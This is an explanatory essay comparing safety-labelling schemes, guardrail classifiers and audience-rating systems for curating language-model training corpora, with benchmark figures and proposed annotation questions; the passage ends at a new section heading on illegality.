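Levels on one scale can't always be converted to levels on another, because two documents that share a level on the first may get different levels on the second. The suicide-prevention guide and the lynching page are both "mild concerns", but BingoGuard puts the guide at 1 and the page at 2 or 3.

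Moving the thresholds does not help, because the scales also rank documents in different orders. The surgical account ranks above the suicide-prevention guide on the five-level scale but below it on the 0-to-5 rubric. Any table that assigned values to "NSFW" and "mild concerns" would have to give one of these documents the wrong value or reverse the two levels. Reversing them would put the erotic story below a page with one mild swear word.

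These schemes disagree because they use different criteria, so two documents can change order from one scheme to another. The lower levels of the five-level scale depend on the audience, and the 0-to-5 rubric weights topic heavily. Arnett and colleagues' scores depend on tone and endorsement, while PKU-SafeRLHF's depend on the resulting harm. Mendu and colleagues' three classes separate discussing a harm from promoting it but don't measure how severe the harm is.

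Converting one category at a time would remove some of the errors. For example, explicit sexual material at BingoGuard's level 4 would mostly become NSFW. But level 3 for sexual content includes both a condom advertisement and a personal account of an erotic show, and only the account is likely to be NSFW. A single score also can't be split into separate scores, because without the annotator's written reason, no one can tell whether a text got a 4 on the 0-to-5 rubric for a slur or a conspiracy theory.

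The schemes also treat personal data differently. Idahl and colleagues record it in a separate yes-or-no field, so a spreadsheet of private home addresses could be "safe" on their scale, with that field set to yes, but score 5 on the 0-to-5 rubric. They exempt public figures and usually the work addresses of academic authors. The 0-to-5 rubric instead depends on consent, which an annotator can seldom judge from the text. BingoGuard puts real identity numbers at level 3 for privacy, and the PKU-SafeRLHF rating depends partly on how many people a leak affects. Microsoft's four categories and Arnett and colleagues' five axes do not cover personal data.

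The schemes disagree just as much about political text. The 0-to-5 rubric penalises brief mentions of political belief, while Qwen3Guard's category for "politically sensitive topics" covers only demonstrably false claims that could deceive the public or cause social harm. An honest opinion column could score 2 on the rubric and be safe under Qwen3Guard. The five-level scale has no political criterion, so an annotator might label a call to overthrow a government safe, or illegal if they take it as promoting a crime.

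Even labels with only two values do not line up. The Qwen team tested its largest model on several public collections of prompts that other teams had labelled safe or unsafe. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number out of 100:

| Test collection | Controversial counted as unsafe | Controversial counted as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

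The two columns use the same model and judgements and differ only in how they treat controversial text. The better treatment was different for each collection. The team's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each collection. This fairly measures how well the model can adapt, but it would overstate performance for a user who has to pick one mode in advance.

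A curator who needs labels on a different scale therefore has to annotate the documents again, which is practical with a small model such as propella-1. Comparing published percentages is harder, since the text may no longer be available to relabel. For example, the share of German FineWeb2 documents labelled above safe includes pages that briefly and appropriately mention a sensitive subject, which Mendu and colleagues would class as topical. So it isn't directly comparable to the share of web text they classed as toxic, even though the two figures look similar.

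## When do context and stated intent change the label?

Schemes label the suicide-prevention guide and the news report differently largely because they give different weight to the writer's purpose. Idahl and colleagues tell annotators to weigh context and intent but give only one line of guidance on each. That leaves a lot to judgement, because "context" can mean at least four things, and some of them are lost when a web page becomes training text.

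### Four kinds of context

The surrounding passage is the text before and after a troubling sentence. Genre is the kind of document, such as a news report, a medical guide, a novel or a court judgment. The speaker's relation to the words is whether the speaker uses or mentions them. Someone who insults a neighbour with a slur uses it, while a reporter who quotes the insult mentions it. The source site is where the text was published, such as a charity's website or an extremist forum.

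Extraction software varies, but it typically treats them as follows:

| Kind of context | What remains in plain text |
|---|---|
| Surrounding passage | Most of it, unless the software removes part as repeated text or a classifier reads only the beginning |
| Genre | Style and vocabulary, but often not the "Opinion" banner or the shelf category of a novel |
| Use or mention | Quotation marks and verbs such as "said", but often not italics, indented quotations or the order of replies in a thread |
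| Source site | Nothing, unless the text names the publisher; the crawl stores the address separately |

A passage that survives extraction may still not reach the classifier. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter that used at most the first 384 tokens of each document. If a page reprinted a racist leaflet and followed it with a 2,000-word refutation, this filter would treat the page like the leaflet alone.

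Genre can also make a label more severe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) includes an advertisement for cannabis sweets that is little more than a string of product names with the words "Buy" and "For Sale". The study's corpus filters passed it, but the guardrail model Llama Guard labelled it unsafe and Qwen3Guard labelled it controversial. One annotator saw a possible "soft invitation" to take the drug. The advertisement invites readers to buy the sweets, whereas a news report could list the same product names without promoting them.

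### Use and mention

Counterspeech, which answers hateful or false claims, often has to repeat them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on pairs of statements. In one pair, the first writer says that Jews are born greedy, and the second repeats the whole claim in order to reply that it comes from medieval stereotypes and has nothing to do with how Jews handle money.

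GPT-4, the best model in the test, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It mistook use for mention only about 4% of the time. When asked only whether a text was hate speech or misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% and 10.2% of the replies, respectively. It flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5% of the others.

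Among replies to hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of those with quotation marks and 7% of those without, even though quotation marks are the plainest sign that someone is mentioning words rather than using them. Gligorić and colleagues suggest this is because people quote word for word when the words are especially severe. The size of the gap is uncertain because few replies contained quotation marks, but replies to misinformation showed a similar gap (25% with quotation marks and 10% without).

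Better instructions removed most of the errors. The new prompt defined the distinction, stated that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Wrongly flagged replies fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. GPT-4 also caught slightly less of the real hate speech (77.6%, down from 80.0%) and the real misinformation (89.6%, down from 92.0%). Current models probably need less help than GPT-4 did, but a definition and a few examples are easy to add to a rubric.

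Counterspeech gets high toxicity scores only partly because it quotes hate speech or repeats slurs. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) ran Perspective API on replies in 104 Reddit forums devoted to hatred. Counterspeech scored lower than hate speech but 88% higher than the other replies in those forums. When they deleted quoted text and replaced common slurs with neutral terms, the scores hardly changed.

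Counterspeech probably gets high toxicity scores because people who argue with racists are often rude themselves. A language model selected the counterspeech, and about a fifth of what it selected was something else, which may have affected the scores slightly. Perspective API defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive people out of a discussion, so a high score for an angry rebuttal is correct by that definition. But the score doesn't measure hatred, and a curator who used it that way would delete many comments that argue against hatred.

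### A label for intent

In 2021, Ngo and colleagues separated text that spreads a harm from text that discusses it. Their filter used a language model to calculate how likely a short racist or jingoistic sentence was to follow the opening of each document. A high likelihood suggested that the document expressed the same view as the sentence. Eleven people then labelled a sample of documents as harmful, expository, counterspeech or non-harmful. Of the documents the filter marked for removal, 9.4% were harmful and 5.9% were expository or counterspeech. Most of the rest were harmless. A weakness of the method is that a racist sentence is more likely to follow the opening of a history of racism than that of a recipe.

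Mendu and colleagues build the distinction into the label. They give each page one of three labels (safe, topical or toxic) for each of five kinds of harm, so a page can be topical for one harm and toxic for another. The table gives an example of each and shows how well GPT-4o recognised toxic pages using their instructions, which they call TTP:

| Harm | Topical | Toxic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
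| Hate and violence | History of riots and protests | Promotion of ethnic hatred | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Ideological harm | Article on why some people believe the Earth is flat | Health disinformation | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Sexual | Clinical advice on sexual health | Text that makes non-consensual acts seem normal | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Illegal activities | Tutorial on ethical hacking | Guide to financial fraud | 0.77 | 0.77 |
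| Self-inflicted harm | Clinical guidelines for eating disorders | Romantic treatment of suicide methods | 0.59 | 0.83 |

Inferring intent can take a lot of guesswork. One of their examples of a toxic page, listed under self-inflicted harm, comes from a soundproofing website and explains how to vomit quickly and quietly. Someone with bulimia might look for that advice, but so might someone with a stomach bug who doesn't want to be overheard.

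To build a test set, they sampled a million pages from Common Crawl and used a deliberately over-inclusive prompt to find about 50,000 related to the five harms. They chose 491 pages that together covered all five, including some unrelated ones for variety. Two specialists, each with more than five years' experience of such material, independently labelled every page. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests that trained people can apply the distinction fairly consistently.

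Across all harms, TTP did better than Perspective API on toxic pages. But Mendu and colleagues wrote the prompt by trial and error to raise its score on this same collection, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new pages. It also did much worse with other models:

| Model given the TTP prompt | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.23 |
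| DeepSeek R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The last model found only 3% of the toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues expected a drop because they had tuned the wording for GPT-4o. All four models are now old, but anyone who uses a published rubric with a different model should retest it on that model.

The prompt failed mainly on pages that only report a hateful statement or a violent incident, and Mendu and colleagues blame these pages for its weak scores on hate and violence. This is the use and mention problem at the scale of a whole page, as with the news report that quotes a slur. Precision was even lower for self-inflicted harm, but the test set had only 12 toxic pages of this kind. The scores are consistent with a prompt that found ten of them and wrongly flagged seven other pages. That is too few to draw conclusions from, but a prompt with this error rate could easily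 flag the clinic's guide.

HarmFormer, a model with 149 million parameters, is meant to label pages more cheaply than the TTP prompt. It was trained on 253,000 pages that TTP had labelled, reads up to 1,024 tokens, and gives a separate label for each of five harms. Its F1 on toxic pages was 0.85 overall but only 0.51 for hate and violence. The test labels also came from TTP, so these scores measure how closely HarmFormer reproduces TTP's labels, including the wrong ones. It reproduces them poorly for hate and violence, where it adds its own mistakes to TTP's.

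Mendu and colleagues also ran TTP on three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The balance of topical and toxic pages varies widely between harms, which the overall shares don't show. In FineWeb, 3.5% of pages are topical for hate and violence and 0.3% are toxic. In Common Crawl, 0.5% of pages are topical for sexual material and 2.2% are toxic. Deleting every page about hate and violence from FineWeb would therefore remove mostly history, news and criticism, while deleting every page about sex from Common Crawl would remove mostly pornography.

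These shares are only as accurate as the prompt's labels, and they are least reliable for rare categories. If TTP mislabeled one in twenty of FineWeb's topical pages on hate and violence as toxic, those errors would make up more than half of the pages it labeled toxic.

### Exceptions written as rules

Platforms usually start from a ban and then list exceptions. YouTube may allow a video that breaks its rules if the video has educational, documentary, scientific or artistic context, but calling it educational is not enough. A reviewer first decides whether the video breaks a rule, then whether it has enough context to excuse it.

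Three kinds of context commonly justify an exception: basic facts about what is shown; condemnation, opposing views or satire; and discouragement. Footage of surgery is more likely to stay up if the video explains which operation it shows and why, and less likely if the title promises to "gross out" viewers. A warning such as "Don't try this at home" may not be enough unless the video also explains what could go wrong.

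YouTube also has rules about where the context must be. Reviewers may disregard anything in the comments, tags or channel description. For subjects such as hate speech, suicide and graphic violence, the context has to be in the video or audio itself, so that viewers get it even when the video is embedded on another website. Training text needs a similar rule, under which annotators should count only the context inside the extracted text, because that is all the model will be trained on.

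YouTube's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* says that reviewers enforce its policies the same way whoever is speaking. This is a reason not to excuse a page in a corpus just because a respectable site published it.

In December 2025, YouTube added public-interest material, such as parliamentary proceedings and campaign speeches, to its list of exceptions (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*). This extends the exceptions beyond the speaker's intent, since a candidate who makes a hateful speech has no educational purpose, but voters have good reason to know what the candidate said. Some criminal statutes also contain exemptions based on purpose.

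YouTube lists some material that context may not excuse, including instructions for suicide, building bombs meant to hurt people, and compromising personal data. The list also includes unmodified copies of videos made by terrorist groups, although someone who reposts one may only want to document it.

Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, use paired lists for a guardrail model, setting out what text "should not" do and what it "can" do:

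| Subject | Can | Should not |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Explain how people commit crimes | Give enough detail to serve as a roadmap |
| Drugs | Describe effects and, in general terms, manufacture | Give step-by-step instructions for making them |
| Suicide | Give statistics and discuss mental health | Describe methods, or romanticise or condone suicide |
| Hate | Discuss hatred without inciting it | Contain slurs |

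The limits on crime and drugs depend on the amount of detail, so applying them doesn't require guessing the writer's motives. The rules on hate are less clear. A news report that quotes a slur discusses hatred without inciting it but also contains a slur, and the lists don't establish which rule takes precedence.

Ghosh and colleagues tell annotators to judge the whole context rather than individual words, and to consider what the author intends. When the context isn't sufficient, annotators can choose "Needs Caution". This was the majority label for 3,840 (13%) of the 29,048 examples that people annotated. The team counted those examples as safe when training its models.

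The lists made little difference to the trained classifier, whose average F1 was 0.812 with the full lists in its prompt and 0.813 with only the main category names. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the underlying model had already learned what the categories meant. The lists may matter more to the people who label the training examples, since the classifier learns the boundary from their labels.

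### Training a classifier to state the intent

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) test whether a classifier improves if it must write down the user's intent before giving a label. They took an existing collection of chatbot prompts and kept those that were hardest to classify, meaning that three small classifiers gave them an average probability of harm between 35 and 65%. Six students then wrote one sentence on what each user wanted and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful.

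The students could infer only intent that the prompt itself supported. They also had to describe the goal without its disguise, so a request for a weapon recipe presented as a scene in a novel would be described as a request for a weapon recipe. They produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts. When Ferrao and colleagues reduced the scale to safe and harmful, agreement between students was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.55. The students' labels contradicted those of the original collection on 27.5% of prompts.

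A model with 8 billion parameters reached an F1 of 0.75 on two validation sets when trained to write the intent before the label, compared with 0.67 when trained to give only the label. The best version also received a reward during training when another model judged that its stated intent matched the student's. Its average F1 over five test collections was 0.836, compared with 0.818 without that reward and 0.815 for GPT-5.4, which had no special training.

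Part of the improvement came from careful labelling. In a separate comparison on the same prompts, replacing the collection's original labels with the students' labels raised the F1 from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the written intents raised it by the same amount again, to 0.822.

The simplest version often repeated a harmful prompt's fictional or educational framing as the user's intent and then labeled the prompt safe. The more elaborate training methods corrected many of these cases, but about 30% of the simplest version's errors, including some on dual-use requests, remained under every method.

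This approach is untested on web pages. Someone who writes a prompt wants something from the chatbot, and an annotator can usually identify what it is. The goal behind a web page can be harder to identify, because its writer may have wanted money, attention or nothing in particular, and may be long dead. Annotators of documents would do better to record what the page helps or encourages its readers to do.

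### Where intent stops helping

If a rule excuses text because its author meant well, annotators have to judge the author's intent from the text, and anyone can write "for educational purposes only". Few web authors are trying to fool a corpus annotator, unlike users who disguise their prompts, but many add disclaimers to satisfy a web host or a lawyer. A disclaimer is therefore weak evidence of purpose and no evidence of content, so a sensible annotator would give the page the same label without it.

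The more serious difficulty is that an author's purpose doesn't limit what anyone can learn from the text. If a safety inspector and a saboteur each write an accurate account of how to disable a factory's alarms, a reader can follow either one, and a model trained on either can learn the steps. Mendu and colleagues class ethical hacking tutorials as topical, which is correct by their definition, but a burglar can use such a tutorial as well as a security consultant can.

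Research on filtering suggests that information and attitude may need different treatment. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it. Studies that filtered toxic text had not found comparably durable protection. The paper hypothesises that filtering can suppress unwanted knowledge, but that a model may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. If so, the factual content of a dual-use document matters more than its tone.

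Annotators should consider intent, because labeling by subject alone would catch the clinic's guide, the history of lynching and the reply to the antisemite along with the saboteur's manual. In FineWeb, it would affect the 10.6% of pages that Mendu and colleagues class as topical as well as the 3.9% they class as toxic. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* describes a sentence of practical health advice that the filter used for Dolma flagged and the other filters passed. One annotator wanted to keep it because people with the condition would otherwise lose useful information. Filters that react to the names of minority groups cause further losses.

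How much the writer's endorsement matters depends on the kind of harm. It matters a great deal for hate speech and the glorification of suicide, which harm people by persuading or wounding them. Harmful instructions are dangerous if they work, whether or not the writer endorses them. An annotator therefore has to check both the writer's attitude and whether the text contains usable detail, and a good result on one check should not cancel a bad result on the other.

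The amount of harmful material a document quotes matters, as well as its attitude towards that material. A terrorist's manifesto with a disapproving preface is, strictly speaking, only quoted, but 80 pages of propaganda can still persuade someone who skips the preface. YouTube deals with this case by refusing to excuse unmodified terrorist videos.

### Questions for a borderline document

None of these schemes combines the rules on detail, voice and quotation in a single procedure. The questions below, drawn from the evidence above, are an attempt to do that for the five-level scale. Nobody has tested them on real pages.

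1. **Leaving aside every disclaimer and statement of purpose, could a reader follow the text to cause serious harm?** If so, it is at least harmful. Naming a danger, or explaining in general how it works, is not enough.
2. **Who is speaking in the objectionable parts?** If it is the writer, label the text for what it says. A quoted person or a character in a novel counts as someone else.
3. **If it is someone else, does the writer endorse the words?** If so, treat them as the writer's own. Plain reporting is not endorsement, and the writer does not have to condemn anything.
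4. **Would the quoted material have the same effect on a reader who skipped the commentary?** If so, give it the label it would get alone.
5. **How explicit, graphic or sensitive is the text that remains?** The answer places it at safe, mild concerns or NSFW.

The question about usable detail comes first because no later answer can override the answer to it. If the text doesn't show who is speaking or what the writer thinks, the annotator should record that doubt, much as the "Needs Caution" label does, instead of guessing from the site's reputation. The annotator should check legality separately.

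Under this order, some security tutorials and some medical or chemical texts will count as harmful even though people have good reasons to read them. A curator can still keep them, but an automatic rule that deletes everything at the harmful level would remove them.

The news report passes the first question because it teaches nothing dangerous. The reporter quotes the slur without endorsing it, and a single quoted word is too little to work as propaganda by itself. The report is a sober account of an ugly incident, which fits "mild concerns". If the extraction software had dropped the quotation marks, "he shouted" would still show who said the slur. If it had dropped "he shouted" as well, the annotator should record doubt.

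The clinic's suicide-prevention guide lists warning signs, suggests how to start a conversation and gives a helpline number. It may also tell families to lock medicines away, which identifies medicines as a danger without explaining how someone could use them for self-harm. The guide passes the first question, and the clinic is clearly not encouraging suicide, so the guide also gets "mild concerns".

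Suppose a second version keeps every sentence of the guide, including the helpline, but adds a section that compares methods in enough detail for a reader to follow. The clinic may mean just as well, perhaps hoping to help relatives understand the risks. This version is still harmful at the first question, despite its compassionate introduction. Under the TTP definitions, an annotator who looked mainly at intent could call both versions topical. The suicide rules in Aegis 2.0 and YouTube's list of material that can't get an exception both distinguish the two versions.

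## How does the intended audience change the label?

Idahl and colleagues ask annotators to consider the audience as well as context and intent, because text that is appropriate for experts may not be safe for general readers. For example, a surgeon can comfortably read a graphic account of an operation, but a patient about to have that operation may prefer not to. The guideline does not specify which reader annotators should have in mind. The choice is harder for a training corpus, because hardly anyone reads one in the ordinary sense.

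### Who reads a training corpus?

The audience could be the people the author was writing for. Almost everything is then suitable, including pornography, since its readers went looking for it. The audience could also be the model, in which case only what the model learns from a page matters, not whether the page would embarrass or upset someone. Or it could be the model's future users, who will never see the page but may get answers based on it.

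Some of those users are children. *CAREBench* (2026) tests child safety using chatbot replies that parents labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. *SaplingGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for adolescents that takes the user's profile into account. Both deal with replies, which a chatbot can adjust to the person asking, but a curator labels a pretraining document once, often before anyone knows who will use the model.

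The published rubrics define safe text for different audiences. On the five-level scale, safe text has to suit general audiences and workplaces. On the 0-to-5 rubric, Maini and colleagues reserve a 0 for text that suits everyone, including children, and warn that text scoring 1 may be unsuitable for the very young. A restaurant's wine list would therefore be safe on the first scale but score 1 on the second because it refers to alcohol. *Follow the Gradient* reused the 0-to-5 rubric to score a training set, so a 0 there also means suitable for children. This makes little difference to a curator who removes only pages that score 3 or more, but one who kept only pages that score 0 would lose pages like the wine list, which are suitable for adults.

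### Film boards

Film boards usually define the audience by age. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rates cinema films from U, for everyone, to 18. It follows published guidelines, which it revises as public opinion changes. Before the 2024 revision, it consulted 12,000 people across the UK. According to the BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* (2024), those consulted had become more concerned about violence at every age rating, and the new guidelines also reflect changed attitudes to drugs, sex and language. An unaltered film can therefore get a different rating if its distributor resubmits it years later.

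Ratings also differ between countries, and the BBFC's newer software separates what a film contains from who may watch it. One tool, Mira, records the strength, severity and timing of each issue in a form the BBFC calls "territory-agnostic", meaning it assumes no particular country's standards. Another, CLEARD, lets a distributor get age ratings for several countries from a single viewing. The BBFC (2025) reported that its German counterpart, the FSK, was seeking official accreditation for CLEARD's ratings.

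BBFC staff, rather than software, still make the final decision. In early tests, the BBFC found a tagging tool 80% accurate at identifying issues. For HBO Max's British launch in March 2026, an AI tool flagged violence, nudity and strong language across the whole catalogue, and staff then set every rating. The BBFC says this took six months and would have taken about 1,570 working days of staff time without the tool.

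### Websites that labelled themselves

In the 1990s, several organisations tried to get something similar for the web by asking site owners to label their own pages. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, devised a label format called PICS. The best-known system that used it was RSACi. According to an announcement on the Politech mailing list, RSACi rated the level of sex, nudity, violence and offensive language on a site. Internet Explorer had a password-protected slider for each, so a parent could choose how much of each to allow.

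RSACi's successor, the Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), replaced the levels with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a site showed bare breasts or gambling. Site owners answered the questions, and ICRA stressed that it did not rate anything itself. Parents could then allow or block each kind of content. Because few would want to go through all 46 terms, ICRA hoped that child welfare groups, churches and film boards would publish ready-made settings.

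Archer (2009), who worked on the ICRA system for more than eight years, recalls in *ICRAfail* that film boards were incredulous at the idea of mapping their ratings to ICRA's terms, because a single unsuitable site that slipped through would have damaged their reputation. Most of the companies that supported ICRA as members never labelled their own websites, and Archer doubts that there were ever as many as 10,000 labelled sites.

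That made labelling fail, because a filter that relies on labels has to treat all unlabelled sites alike. It must either block most of the web or give up most of the protection. Archer later repeated the warning, in *Why simple content labelling is guaranteed to fail*, for anyone tempted to try again. The subject is now under discussion again, and *Report from the IAB/W3C Workshop on Age-Based Restrictions on Content Access* (Nottingham and Thomson, 2026) describes a meeting that two internet standards bodies held about it.

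A corpus curator doesn't need authors to cooperate, because an annotator model labels every page. ICRA tried much the same thing with ICRAplus, a program that let commercial filters plug in, analyse unlabelled sites and report the results as ICRA labels. The idea was sound, but ICRAplus failed as consumer software, and some users had to reformat their hard drives to remove it.

Other difficulties do carry over. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Web content labelling* mentions that British politicians had told civil servants to put ICRA labels on government websites. One Home Office page reported public attitudes to drugs in formal English and quoted members of the public who swore. Declaring bad language on the label would have given the wrong impression of the site, but denying it would have been false. ICRA's last vocabulary, which it never used, had a term for text that discusses facts and issues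 in a way that assumes adult readers. The five-level scale has no such term, though "mild concerns" would probably work.

ICRA also stopped calling its vocabulary "neutral and objective". Critics had pointed out that listing a subject, such as offensive language or the promotion of weapons, implies that somebody should worry about it, and that leaving a subject out implies that nobody needs to.

### App stores

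App stores still rely on self-description, but they can require it. Developers fill in separate questionnaires for Apple's and Google's stores, and the answers determine the age rating. *QwenSafe* (Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2026) found that in Australia the game *The Sims FreePlay* was rated 15+ in Apple's store and R18+ in Google's. Apple's listing cited reasons including sexual content, alcohol and tobacco, while Google's cited simulated gambling and in-game purchases. Netflix was rated 12+ in both stores, but for almost entirely different reasons, which the age rating alone doesn't show.

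Denipitiyage and colleagues trained a model to check developers' answers against each app's screenshots and description. They tested it on 981 popular iPhone apps and 12 of Apple's content descriptors, such as "realistic violence". The model found, on average, 51% of the descriptors that developers had declared. It was worse at grading them as mild or strong: it recognised 34% of the mild cases and 55% of the strong ones, and only 27% of its "strong" labels were correct. Screenshots and descriptions show only part of an app, so they may have lacked evidence for some descriptors.

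The model also flagged undeclared content in 9.37% of the apps. This figure is hard to interpret because the first test treats the developers' declarations as correct and the second treats them as suspect. In each of these apps, either the model or the developer could be wrong.

### Not safe for whose work?

Archer explains that bloggers began marking links "NSFW" as a courtesy, so that people reading at work wouldn't open something a boss or colleague might object to. Whether the label fits a page therefore depends on the workplace as well as the page. For example, a photograph of a wound that hospital staff would view as part of their job would be an unpleasant surprise in an accounts department.

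What counts as safe also varies with place and time. Archer asks how skimpy a swimsuit must be before it counts as nudity, and expects different answers in Reykjavik and Riyadh. The BBFC's consultation shows attitudes changing within one country. An annotator model, however, learns its notion of a workplace from the models that labelled its training examples, and applies that notion to every language. Idahl and colleagues note that age-appropriate content differs across cultures, but they do so in their guidance on reading level rather than on safety.

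Their definition of NSFW covers text that is unsafe for work "or general audiences", so text gets the label if it is unsafe for either one. The surgical account is safe for a surgeon's work, but it is labeled NSFW because it is unsafe for general audiences.

### Testing different levels of strictness

Companies that moderate chatbots face a version of this problem, since a children's app and an adult fiction site need different rules. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether existing guardrail models can adapt to such differences. Its benchmark, FlexBench, has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies from public moderation collections, each graded benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Half are benign, and the rest are split evenly among the other four grades.

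The test has three settings. The strict one counts everything above benign as unsafe, the moderate one also accepts low, and the loose one accepts everything up to moderate. Most of the models give a probability that a text is unsafe, or a severity level, so Ding and colleagues used a separate set of examples to choose a new cutoff for each model in each setting. The scores below are F1 for prompts, and they include FlexGuard, the model that Ding and colleagues built:

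| Setting | Share of prompts that are unsafe | Qwen3Guard | BingoGuard | FlexGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 83.0 | 81.8 | 84.0 |
| Moderate | 37.5% | 75.2 | 72.5 | 83.1 |
| Loose | 25% | 67.1 | 68.3 | 78.3 |

Qwen3Guard's score was 19.2% lower in its worst setting than in its best, a drop of about 16 points. Ding and colleagues report a relative drop of 15.7% for BingoGuard, but the drop calculated from their scores is 16.5%.

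Some of this comes from the share of unsafe items rather than from strictness. F1 tends to drop when that share is smaller, because false alarms make up more of what the model flags. A model that catches 80% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones has an F1 of 80 when half the prompts are unsafe and 67 when a quarter are, even though its error rates are the same in both cases.

The adjusted cutoffs were also sometimes poor. When half the items are unsafe, flagging every item gives an F1 of 66.67, which is what Llama Guard 3 scored in the strict setting on both prompts and replies. WildGuard, another guardrail model, scored 54.55 on replies in the moderate setting, which also matches flagging everything. With its ordinary cutoff, it scored 77.54.

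Even so, the models seem to have trouble adapting. FlexGuard lost only 6.8% under the same change in the share of unsafe prompts. On replies, Qwen3Guard did worst in the strict setting, where the larger share of unsafe items should have helped it. Training a model to separate safe from unsafe examples doesn't necessarily teach it to rank the unsafe ones by severity, and moving a cutoff works only if the ranking is right.

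The tiers are somewhat uncertain. A language model proposed each label, two people checked it in turn, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. This raised the pace from about 25 items an hour to 90. The model's labels agreed with the human ones on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies. Ding and colleagues report the same two figures for a different comparison, in which people labelled 1,000 training examples from scratch, so one pair may be a mistake. Which comparison the figures describe matters because people who correct a suggested label are likely to agree with it more often than people who label from scratch.

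### A score with a movable threshold

FlexGuard gives each text a harm category and a risk score from 0 to 100. The scale has five tiers of 20 points each, so the default threshold is 20 for the strict setting, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. A user with some labelled examples can instead try every threshold on them and keep the one that works best.

Ding and colleagues took their training data from two collections whose examples were already marked safe or unsafe. A large language model scored each example against a detailed rubric. They then rescaled the scores to between 0 and 40 for safe examples and between 40 and 100 for unsafe ones, so a raw score of 70 became 28 for text marked safe and 82 for text marked unsafe. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the results, first by imitation and then by rewarding it for choosing the right category and getting close to the target score.

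Training on graded scores raised the base model's average on prompts from 64.3, when it learned only from safe and unsafe labels, to 81.8 for the finished FlexGuard. But the squeezing step ties the score to a particular audience. The line at 40 reflects the judgement of whoever labelled the two collections, so a user who moves the threshold is choosing to be stricter or looser than those labellers.

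A numeric score would let a curator rate every document in a corpus once and choose the threshold later, but nobody has shown that this works. Ding and colleagues tested only English chat text, and their rubric uses questions suited to prompts, such as how clearly the user is asking for steps. The rubric adds 3 points if the risky theme fills at least half the prompt and 1 point if it fills 30 to 50%, so a long novel with one explicit scene would get no points for quantity.

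A single threshold also can't express most differences between audiences. Ding and colleagues note that the platform X permits properly labeled adult sexual content, while some Reddit communities restrict it. If X raised a single threshold far enough to admit that content, it would also admit hate speech with the same score. X would need a higher threshold for sexual content only. FlexGuard's categories would allow this, but the three settings of FlexBench don't test it.

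### Deciding the audience now or later

A curator can build one audience into the safety level, as both the five-level scale and the 0-to-5 rubric do, or store audience information separately and decide what to keep when filtering. The first option is simpler, which matters a lot. While ICRA struggled with its 46 terms, the American pornography industry adopted a single tag that means only "restricted to adults" and is identical on every page. Archer, writing in 2009, thought the tag was rather successful. But it is meant only to keep children out, whereas a corpus may be used to train several models for different audiences.

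Storing the audience separately only helps if the field records who the text is suitable for. Propella-1's audience field records how much knowledge a text assumes, so it would label a gardening article for adults "general" and might label an erotic story the same way. Someone building a children's model would lose the gardening article by keeping only the "children" pages, but adding the "general" pages might let in the erotic story.

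Recording the youngest suitable age would be better, but ages go out of date. Denipitiyage and colleagues note that Apple has replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and had to give developers a new questionnaire. The most durable record is a description of what the text contains, such as explicit sex, graphic injury or swearing, and how much of it there is. A curator can work out an audience from the description, but can't recover the description from an age. ICRA had to do this kind of conversion when Microsoft asked for an updated rating file for Internet Explorer 7, deriving levels from its yes-or-no terms because the browser could read only sliding scales.

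If a model misses half of the descriptors, as happened with the apps, a children's filter built on them will let through a lot of unsuitable material. Web text should be easier to label because the annotator sees the text itself rather than an advertisement for it, but a curator would want to test each field before relying on it.

The intended audience should affect only some levels. It can reasonably decide between safe, mild concerns and NSFW, where the worry is that the text will upset or embarrass the reader. Working instructions for a poison, however, endanger people other than the reader. A toxicologist may have good reasons to read them, but a public chatbot can't reliably verify who is asking for them. The harmful level should therefore stay fixed unless the developer controls who can use the model.

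On balance, deciding later is the better design, which adds to the case for recording harm and explicitness separately. The same annotations could then serve both a reading tutor for eight-year-olds, whose developer would drop the surgical account, and an assistant for surgeons, whose developer would keep it. A curator with room for only one label should at least name the reader in the rubric, for example "an adult with no specialist training", so that all annotators have the same reader in mind.

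## What can "illegal" mean when laws differ between countries?

"Illegal" is one of the hardest of the five levels to apply, even though the curator doesn't choose the law. The same text can be lawful or criminal depending on who holds it, for what purpose and in which country, so an annotator can't simply look up the answer.

### Three meanings of the word

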